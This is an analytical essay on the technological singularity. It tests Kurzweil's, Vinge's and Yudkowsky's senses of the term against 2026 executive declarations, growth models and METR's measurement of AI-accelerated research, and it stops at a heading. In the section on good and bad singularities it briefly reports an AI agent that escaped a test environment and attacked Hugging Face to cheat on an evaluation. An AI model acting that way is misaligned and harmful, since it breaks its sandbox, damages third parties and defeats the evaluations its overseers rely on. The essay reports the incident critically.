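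This part of the plan fits badly with the rest of the chapter. Kurzweil agreed that people can't handle existential risks by trial and error, and he cited Yudkowsky's warning that the designers of a self-improving AI must get it right the first time. But a market works largely by trial and error, so his answer depends on progress coming in steps small enough that no single mistake is fatal. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the book treats the threats from AI much less thoroughly than those from genetics and nanotechnology. The complaint is fair, since Kurzweil gave detailed designs for controlling nanobots, while his protection against AI depends mainly on the expected merger.

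Kurzweil distinguished the singularity from a good outcome. At one point he wrote of the need for a "constructive" singularity, meaning one that avoids destruction by nanobots or domination by a malicious AI. He would not have needed the adjective if he thought every singularity was good.

### The objection from complexity

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's timetable in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in MIT Technology Review. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming" (Allen and Greaves, 2011).

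Allen and Greaves started from the gap between hardware and software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs their argument as giving three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They doubted that any of these would succeed by 2045, mainly because of a "complexity brake", which they described in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). The closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance in understanding makes the remaining work look harder.

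Kurzweil's model assumes that computing always yields new knowledge at the same rate, but problems may get harder as knowledge grows. If a unit of computing yields half as much new knowledge each time the stock of knowledge doubles, and spending stays constant, knowledge and computing power grow by a fixed amount each year rather than exponentially. Past computer prices can't show how quickly problems get harder in brain science.

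Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He said he had written the book to answer such criticisms, including the claims that software lags behind hardware and that the brain is too complicated. This complaint shows at most that Allen was careless, so the answer to the complexity brake has to come from the book itself.

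Kurzweil argued that a system can be simpler at a higher level than at a lower one. The physics of a single transistor is complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. Similarly, researchers might model what a region of the brain does without modelling every detail of its neurons. He also accused experts of "scientist's pessimism", which comes from being too close to today's difficulties. The human genome project finished on time, although in 1990 some biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe the genome in fifteen years, because a year's work had covered only one ten-thousandth of it.

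The point about levels is good because it shows that a whole can be intelligible even if its parts are complicated. The genome example is weaker because transcribing the genome meant collecting data, which faster machines can speed up directly. Allen and Greaves were worried about understanding, and understanding what the genome does is a different task from transcribing it.

Since then, AI has advanced mainly by the third route. Developers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text without first working out how the brain thinks. This weakens the objection from the complexity of the brain, but it also means that Kurzweil was wrong to call copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". He came closer elsewhere in the 2001 essay, where he predicted that computers would learn to read by the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

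### The dates in 2026

Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. A critical book chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), reports his forecasts that AI will match people at "everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. Both forecasts differ from the 2005 versions. The earlier forecast for 2029 was that a machine would pass the Turing test, which it could do without being able to do everything a person can. The earlier calculation for 2045 compared the world's new computers with humanity's existing brains, and that ratio could reach a billion even if nobody merged with AI.

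With three years to go, the forecast for 2029 no longer looks outlandish. As Mills reported, a mathematician at Anthropic has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI. But "everything that any human being can do" is a much higher standard than the one Genewein and colleagues set for AGI. It includes the best specialists' work as well as ordinary jobs, and a system that proves famous theorems could still fail at some of that work.

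The nanotechnology Kurzweil predicted is much further behind. He expected nanobots to defeat engineered viruses during the 2020s, and factories based on nanotechnology to make almost any product from cheap materials. Neither the nanobots nor the factories exist. People reach today's AI through screens and microphones, and the models run in data centres.

This delay affects safety as well as the timetable. Kurzweil trusted advanced AI mainly because he expected it to be part of the people who used it. If AI reaches human level while still separate from people, its developers will have to give it good values in some other way.

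## Three meanings of singularity, tested on claims that it has begun

Vinge's singularity depends on minds that outthink people, while Kurzweil's depends on computing power that keeps doubling, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. This became a practical problem in 2026, when several technology executives announced that the singularity had started or was close, and most didn't say which one they meant.

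### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a blog post, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing three schools of thought into "Singularity paste". He gave each school a core claim and a stronger one.

The accelerating change school includes Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it is wrong to expect only as much change in the future as in the past. Its stronger claim is that technological change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when inventions such as AI will arrive.

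Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a world with smarter minds will be fundamentally different from anything people know. Its stronger claim is that nobody can predict such a world at all, because only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman one would do.

Yudkowsky put Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school, which holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the stronger version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits any physical limit.

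The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone forecasts the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast is worthless if the strong event horizon claim is right, because no one can predict what superhuman minds will do. If the strong intelligence explosion claim is right, progress will be much faster than forecast, because machines will be doing the research at their own speed. Both objections apply to Kurzweil's date of 2045, since his calculation runs for more than a decade after the world's new computers match all human brains. The strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, because predicting that self-improving machines will rapidly approach the physical limits means predicting what happens after superhuman minds appear.

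Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the term and found the same three main groups. Some of the other meanings are quite different. One is the moment when progress is fastest and begins to slow down. Another is progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible.

Sandberg also described how superintelligence could appear without any acceleration. If machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low level, people notice little until it reaches the narrow range of human ability. It then passes through that range quickly and seems to leap ahead.

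### Quantity, acceleration and discontinuity

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) identifies acceleration and discontinuity as what the various accounts of the singularity have in common. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad turns this into a three-part definition, in which a singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that this acceleration will lead to a break in human history.

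Naming the quantity matters because growth in one is weak evidence of growth in another. Kurzweil mainly used computing per dollar, Good used intelligence, and other writers have used total economic output. Computing per dollar can double every year or two while the economy grows by two per cent a year.

The break in history is harder to measure. Eden and colleagues trace the idea to black holes more than to mathematics. Quantities such as density become meaningless at the centre of a black hole, and an IQ score might become just as meaningless for a superintelligent mind. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) later added superintelligence to the definition as a third element, explaining that the earlier version had assumed it. This excludes a singularity that people bring about with excellent tools but no superhuman minds.

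The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but doubts the discontinuity. He argues that the arrival of superhuman minds would be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. He may be right, but a change that is minor on that scale can still end human history.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Thorstad points out that "accelerating growth" can mean two things. In exponential growth, only absolute growth accelerates. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 at equal intervals adds more each time, but its relative growth stays at 100 per cent per interval. In hyperbolic growth, relative growth accelerates too, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

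Exponential growth never reaches a singular point. If a quantity doubles every 12 months, it is 1,024 times as large after ten years and about 10^30 times as large after a century, but it is finite on every date. The point where the curve appears to turn vertical depends on the scale of the graph.

Now suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. Their total never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If t is the time in months, the quantity at each doubling is 24/(24 − t), which is undefined at t = 24.

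| Month | Doubling every 12 months | Each doubling half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 23.25 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 24 | 4 | infinite |

Both quantities double in the first year, and they still look fairly similar at 18 months. The hyperbolic one completes its tenth doubling about 17 hours before the deadline and its twentieth, which brings the total increase to a millionfold, about one minute before it.

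The equation dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is the growing quantity and g and φ are constants, covers both kinds of growth. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity on a finite date. For example, if X starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year, it reaches infinity after 10 years when φ is 2 and after 100 years when φ is 1.1. In a model of knowledge, a φ above 1 means that each piece of knowledge contributes more to further discovery as people know more. Sandberg thought his most solid finding was that even small increasing returns of this kind can produce radical growth.

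Kurzweil's model avoids infinity only because it assumes that the resources available for computing grow independently of what people discover. Sandberg saw no clear reason for this assumption. If new knowledge also made the economy richer, and the richer economy bought more computers, the model would reach infinity in a finite time.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a model with such a loop in 1985. The loop begins when machines roughly match human researchers. With more researchers, human or artificial, the price of computing falls faster, and cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers. If the first year's spending buys as much research capacity as the whole human community supplies, the model reaches infinity in 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it still takes only 21.5 years.

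No real quantity follows such a formula all the way to infinity. Sandberg compares the infinity to those in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. A growth formula must therefore fail by the date at which it reaches infinity. Something dramatic may happen before then, or growth may slow down.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbola describes human population. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois predicted in a paper in *Science* that doomsday would fall on Friday, 13 November 2026. As Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they had fitted a simple model to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958.

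Their formula put the population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday, so it doubled whenever the remaining time halved, as in the 24-month example. Crowding usually slows the growth of an animal population, but von Foerster's group reasoned that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population might cope with nature better and grow faster. They expected food production to keep up, and saw the danger as people running out of room. Time headed part of its report "Squeezed to Death".

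The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth, which Sandberg summarises. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so the population grows at a rate proportional to its square.

The forecast was fairly accurate for decades. In 1994, about halfway to doomsday, Willms found that the population was slightly larger than predicted. After that, the population grew more slowly than the formula predicted. The formula gave about 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. On doomsday, there were a little over 8 billion.

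Sandberg puts the failure much earlier, around 1970. Both dates make sense. A hyperbola requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, and the world's growth rate peaked in the late 1960s. But the population was by then ahead of the curve, which took until the mid-1990s to catch up, so the total continued to match the formula for about 25 years after the growth rate stopped rising.

The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the model's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. That can't be the whole explanation, because birth rates also fell in countries with plenty of food, a change the equation didn't allow for. The model had fitted nearly two thousand years of data, while most of the evidence that people now offer for a singularity covers a few years or even a few months.

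### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in January that "we have entered the technological singularity". According to LaPresse (2026), he called it a point of no return, like an event horizon, arguing that AI was growing exponentially. He was mixing two schools, since exponential growth has no point at which return becomes impossible. A few weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that he had responded to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents talk to each other, by saying that this was "just the very early stages of the singularity".

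The founders of Stripe, a payments company, dated the start of the singularity to 1 January. In late April Patrick Collison told a conference audience that it was day 120 of the singularity, according to Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. Stripe (2026) gave the start date in an August letter to investors and said the company had been operating on that basis.

Demis Hassabis was more careful. According to *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), he closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", a line he and his colleagues had debated beforehand. Foothills come before the mountain, so he was saying that the singularity is near. A month later, he left the judgement to hindsight, telling an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026)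 that people would realise this in ten years.

Sam Altman said in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". But on a podcast released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. These statements are compatible only if he used the word in different senses. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era*, interprets the July remark as a claim about a feedback loop in which AI tools help people build better AI. In December, Altman talked about models much smarter than people, whose abilities are hard to foresee.

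Jack Clark of Anthropic gave the fullest argument, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep up, and says there is now convincing evidence that it has begun.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, dismisses the claims by Altman and Musk and adds that nobody even knows what "singularity" means. He has a point about most of these statements, but if nobody knows that, nobody can be sure that the singularity has not arrived. Yudkowsky's three meanings, however, are clear enough to test.

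### Evidence of accelerating change

This school's core claim was also true in 1900, so it can't show that a singularity began in 2026. A singularity that starts on a particular date requires a jump in growth rates. The jump should appear in several fields whose growth doesn't simply reflect growth in the others, and last long enough to rule out an ordinary boom.

Stripe's founders wrote that they "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the creation of new firms. The company told Kahn that sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year, its biggest jump ever, and that incorporations through its service for new companies had more than doubled. The typical new customer was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage.

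These are large changes, but Stripe's customers are not a representative sample of the economy. The founders acknowledge in the letter that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US census data, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. If AI lets one person do a small team's work, the number of firms can rise quickly without much change in national output.

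80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400 per cent. Revenue that grew 85-fold every year would soon exceed world output, so this growth has to slow, as population growth did.

Clark's case rests on science. For half a century, he says, most countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher's productivity has fallen. Reversing that decline would break a long trend. As early signs, he cites AI systems that contribute key ideas to famous mathematical problems, viruses designed from scratch by researchers using AI, and models that operate laboratory equipment remotely. The examples show that AI can do several kinds of research, and in mathematics the increase in output is already enormous. But they do not measure the productivity of science as a whole, where slow experiments and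 clinical trials may limit the gains.

Clark also presented scenarios for the American economy in 2030. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the figures. Without extra effects from AI, the economy would grow by about 2 per cent a year and reach $33.5 trillion. AI would add 1.6 per cent to that total in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in the substantial one and 32.4 per cent in the extreme one, in which AI takes over complex research and improves itself. In the extreme scenario, the economy would be growing by 15.4 per cent a year by 2030.

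Those are projections, so they can't show that a singularity has begun. They are also modest by the standard of Robin Hanson's model, which divides world economic history into eras of hunting, farming and industry. According to Sandberg's summary, growth became roughly a hundred times faster at each change of era, while going from 2 to 15.4 per cent is less than an eightfold increase.

By the end of 2026, change had clearly accelerated in software and mathematics, and METR's estimate suggests that it had in AI research too. A similar acceleration across the whole economy is still a forecast. It is therefore reasonable to say that the singularity has begun if the term requires only rapid acceleration in a few important fields, but not if it requires the whole economy to speed up.

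### Evidence of an event horizon

Evidence of a singularity in this sense would be that people fail to foresee events because they can't follow the minds causing them. Failed predictions alone are not enough. Stripe's founders wrote that the world is becoming harder to predict and that events have already proved many wise people's forecasts wrong, but Sandberg notes that experts are usually bad at long-term forecasting even without a singularity.

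The people who announced the singularity still make forecasts. Clark called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and then gave estimates of American output in 2030. Altman said in December that he could not confidently predict 2029, but he expected AI to eliminate the common cold. If the strong event horizon claim were true and we had already crossed the horizon, nobody would have reason to believe these forecasts.

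In December, Altman proposed that governments limit how much smarter than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Such a limit makes sense only if people can still make good predictions now, and so only if the horizon is still ahead.

Mathematics offers a more direct test, because people can check whether they understand a proof. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs that OpenAI released in October. AI is producing results faster than people can absorb them, which fits Clark's definition of the singularity. But people can still understand a proof that takes a year to work through. An event horizon in mathematics would mean proofs that computers could verify but no mathematician could ever understand.

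The core claim also requires minds that are generally smarter than people, not just smarter in some fields. Today's models surpass nearly everyone at mathematics but still do badly at some ordinary work, so they fall short of Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence. The event horizon has not arrived, although Vinge's milder claim that progress will become harder to understand is starting to come true.

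### Evidence of an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would improve the next mainly through its own work, and each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement of similar size. Evidence of an explosion would have to show this pattern over several rounds, because a single large jump could come from extra money or one good idea.

Doubling times would help to identify the kind of growth. If some agreed measure of AI ability doubled in 12 months, then 6, then 3, growth would be hyperbolic so far, whereas if every doubling took 12 months, it would be exponential, however impressive the models became. The growth rate deserves more attention than the total because, in the population data, the rate began to fall about 25 years before the total fell behind the curve.

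AI now does much of the work of building AI, so the loop partly exists. According to Mullick, sceptics reply that people still set the objectives, build the infrastructure and evaluate the results. Those tasks can limit the loop's speed, because it can go no faster than its slowest necessary step. If human evaluation took a month, each new generation of AI would take at least a month, even if AI made every other step instantaneous.

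Clark and Altman both declared that the singularity had begun, but both place the decisive step in the future. Clark forecasts that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In December, Altman described full recursive self-improvement ("full RSI") as a button that nobody has yet pushed. He was not very confident that pushing it would go well for people, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far the process may go. Nobody has yet shown that the gains from AI improving itself compound in the way an intelligence explosion requires.

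### Good and bad singularities

Showing that the singularity has begun in any of these senses would not settle whether the result is good, because the same acceleration can produce new medicines and new kinds of attack. Altman welcomed the singularity in July, but Fortune (2026) reported his remark alongside an incident from a few days earlier, in which an AI agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Musk responded to a post about recent advances, including that incident, by writing "We are in the Singularity".

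Clark told the IMF to expect "great wealth and potentially great peril". According to *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a report on the lecture by the Chinese news agency 财联社, he thinks humans control AI for now but have only a few years left to build safeguards. So in his view the singularity has begun, but its outcome is still undecided.

In 1993, Vinge named human extinction as one possible result of the singularity. In notes for a later talk called *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) described the singularity as the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. He was probably contrasting it with disasters such as nuclear war that would prevent it, rather than claiming that every singularity would be safe.

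The shape of a growth curve also doesn't show whether the outcome will be good or catastrophic. Von Foerster's group called the point where their hyperbola reached infinity "doomsday" because the growing quantity was the human population, and people need space. If the quantity is intelligence, growth along the same curve could end disease or end humanity, depending on what the intelligence is used for and who controls it.

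## Is the singularity hypothesis mere speculation?

No one has yet proved that the gains compound, so a sceptic can reasonably ask whether the intelligence explosion is more than a guess. In 2010 few academics had discussed it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) regretted this and suspected that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put them off. He set out the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

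### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
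3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument makes a much weaker claim about timing than Kurzweil's timetable does. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the argument would then amount to little more than the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. For example, if machines never gain the ability to design much better machines, the argument is wrong.

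One argument for expecting human-level AI, made by Chalmers, is that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would be AI. Some philosophers deny that a computer could do what a brain does, and others say that a simulated brain would have no mind. Chalmers avoided the second objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

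Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. Software has since advanced much faster than that remark suggests, and the premise that AI will reach human level now meets less resistance. Even Thorstad, who rejects the conclusion, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. Chalmers supported the step to AI+ by pointing out that computer technology keeps advancing, so machines are unlikely to stop at the level of an average person.

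Most of the controversy is about the step from AI+ to AI++, where Chalmers relied on Good's argument about machines that design better machines. That argument does not lead to superintelligence if the gains shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. To rule this out, Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this "proportionality thesis" by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

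Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He also thinks that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet much worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound. A single example can't show that a pattern will hold over many generations of machines, and Chalmers needs it to hold until machines are as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice.

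### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's own case begins with how much growth advocates of the singularity hypothesis expect. They think machines will become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and ordinary exponential growth would often take too long to get there. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Advocates therefore tend to assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims so unlikely to begin with that they need very strong evidence, and he thinks their supporters offer only suggestive considerations.

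His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. Economists whom Thorstad cites calculated that research productivity in semiconductors also fell, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by using vastly more labour and capital. AI systems doing research might cope better than people with large amounts of knowledge, but Thorstad argues that they would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

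Bottlenecks also limit how much a process can speed up. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and nobody can make all of that thousands of times faster overnight.

Growth also runs into physical limits. The best chips use transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Chalmers accepted that physics sets a limit but thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near it. If he was right, physical limits could eventually stop an intelligence explosion and still allow machines far more intelligent than people.

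Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. The largest number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would believe. Researchers found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. On this pattern, intelligence would grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

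These points also count against Bostrom's argument for hyperbolic growth. Bostrom calculates the speed of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. For growth to be hyperbolic, difficulty must also fall as intelligence rises. To support this, Bostrom supposes that AI systems doubled in capacity every 18 months in the past while human effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, as the semiconductor figures show, and that hardware capacity is a poor measure of intelligence.

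### Weak and strong versions

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson answer criticisms like these in the paper "Rebooting the Singularity". They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which requires the sustained, accelerating growth that Thorstad doubts, from a weak version, which requires only a period of rapid progress after AI becomes able to do AI research. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety.

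The bottleneck objection is stronger against an unlimited explosion than against the weak version. If a tenth of AI research can never go faster, the research as a whole can speed up at most tenfold. That would prevent an unlimited explosion but still allow ten years of progress in one year, which is enough for the weak version. The weak version is also a less extraordinary claim, so Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is easier to meet.

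Whether growth could accelerate as the strong version requires depends on how quickly research gets harder. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson describe this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is the AI performance developers get from a given amount of computing. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time total research doubles, and if r is 0.5, it doubles once for every two doublings of research.

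Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. When software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes a year |
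|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | 64 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 16 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 1.6 months |

Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. So even if research gets steadily harder, as Thorstad says it does, growth can still accelerate if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

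In Thorstad's semiconductor figures, research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, which is just over four doublings. Over the same period, a chip's transistor count, doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also arrive at about five, using computing per dollar. They expect a lower figure for thinking alone, since much of the investment went into other things, but they think it is probably still above 1. The history that Thorstad cites as evidence of falling productivity is therefore also evidence that a chip industry run by AI could accelerate.

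For software, the estimates are much closer to the dividing line. Davidson and colleagues report that the research group Epoch AI put r between 0.8 and 3.5 across several areas of computing. Davidson's own later estimate, with Tom Houlden, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. As the table shows, that range runs from near-stagnation to an explosion. Davidson and colleagues give about even odds that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress. The odds rise to about 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips, and to 90 per cent if robots build the chip factories too. All these odds leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

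Even a low r is compatible with the weak version. Suppose a company has been doubling its software efficiency every year, and handing the research to AI makes progress ten times faster at first. With r at 0.5, the next four doublings take 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months, so efficiency rises sixteenfold in 18 months instead of four years. The fifth doubling then takes 19 months, longer than the year it took before AI did the research.

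With r at 1.2 and the same start, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 11 months, so something would have to stop the growth. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about ten trillion times more efficient before it reached its limits. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined has produced one advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier language models. Ten trillion is slightly more than four successive thousandfold increases, so they expect about four more such advances from software. This fits Thorstad's point that abilities grow far more slowly than their inputs. But four such advances from a system that could already do AI research could still change the world a great deal.

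### Counting copies as researchers

The calculation assumes that twice as many copies of an AI do twice as much useful research. Critics object that copies of one system share blind spots, while each new human researcher brings different training and ideas. Science often advances through disagreement, and a company staffed by identical copies of one engineer might be prone to groupthink. Critics also point out that language models need exponentially more computing power to get linear gains in accuracy.

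Kirk-Giannini replies that the comparison with accuracy is misleading, because the accuracy figures measure how well a model does on one problem, whereas the copies would work on many at once. He suggests that a laboratory would gain more from another copy of its best engineer than from another person from the job market, because a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, while each copy is as good as the original and can learn a new specialism.

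The reply is convincing for the first few copies but less so for the millionth, and small losses matter a great deal when r is close to 1. If r is 1.2, doubling the number of copies must produce at least 1.78 times as much useful research for growth to keep accelerating. If it produces only 1.7 times as much, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Nobody has measured how much more useful research a doubling produces when there are already large numbers of AI researchers.

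Researchers also need time to test their ideas. Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Davidson and colleagues, so even brilliant researchers would have to wait for results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that such delays would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and could make each round shorter as the models improve. This is plausible, but researchers would have to split the same efficiency gains between running quicker experiments and building better models.

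### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Published estimates of r come mostly from research that people did, whereas METR studied a company, Anthropic, where AI was already doing part of the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the measurements. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

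METR was less certain than this interval suggests, saying that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Its estimate is lower when it includes other companies' models, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less well tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and they test well-defined tasks, so the speed-up in more open-ended work could be different.

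METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration. It is much less certain how much AI contributed, and thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So METR observed a partial loop, in which AI makes human researchers faster.

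The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders looking only at public models would have seen a weaker trend.

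Readers cannot fully check the result because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. It said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They cover important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers who saw it struggled to choose between them. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which bears directly on Thorstad's objection, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

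METR has some independence from the company. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny notes that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. These disclosures are to its credit, but they don't replace the missing evidence.

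### Anthropic's threshold

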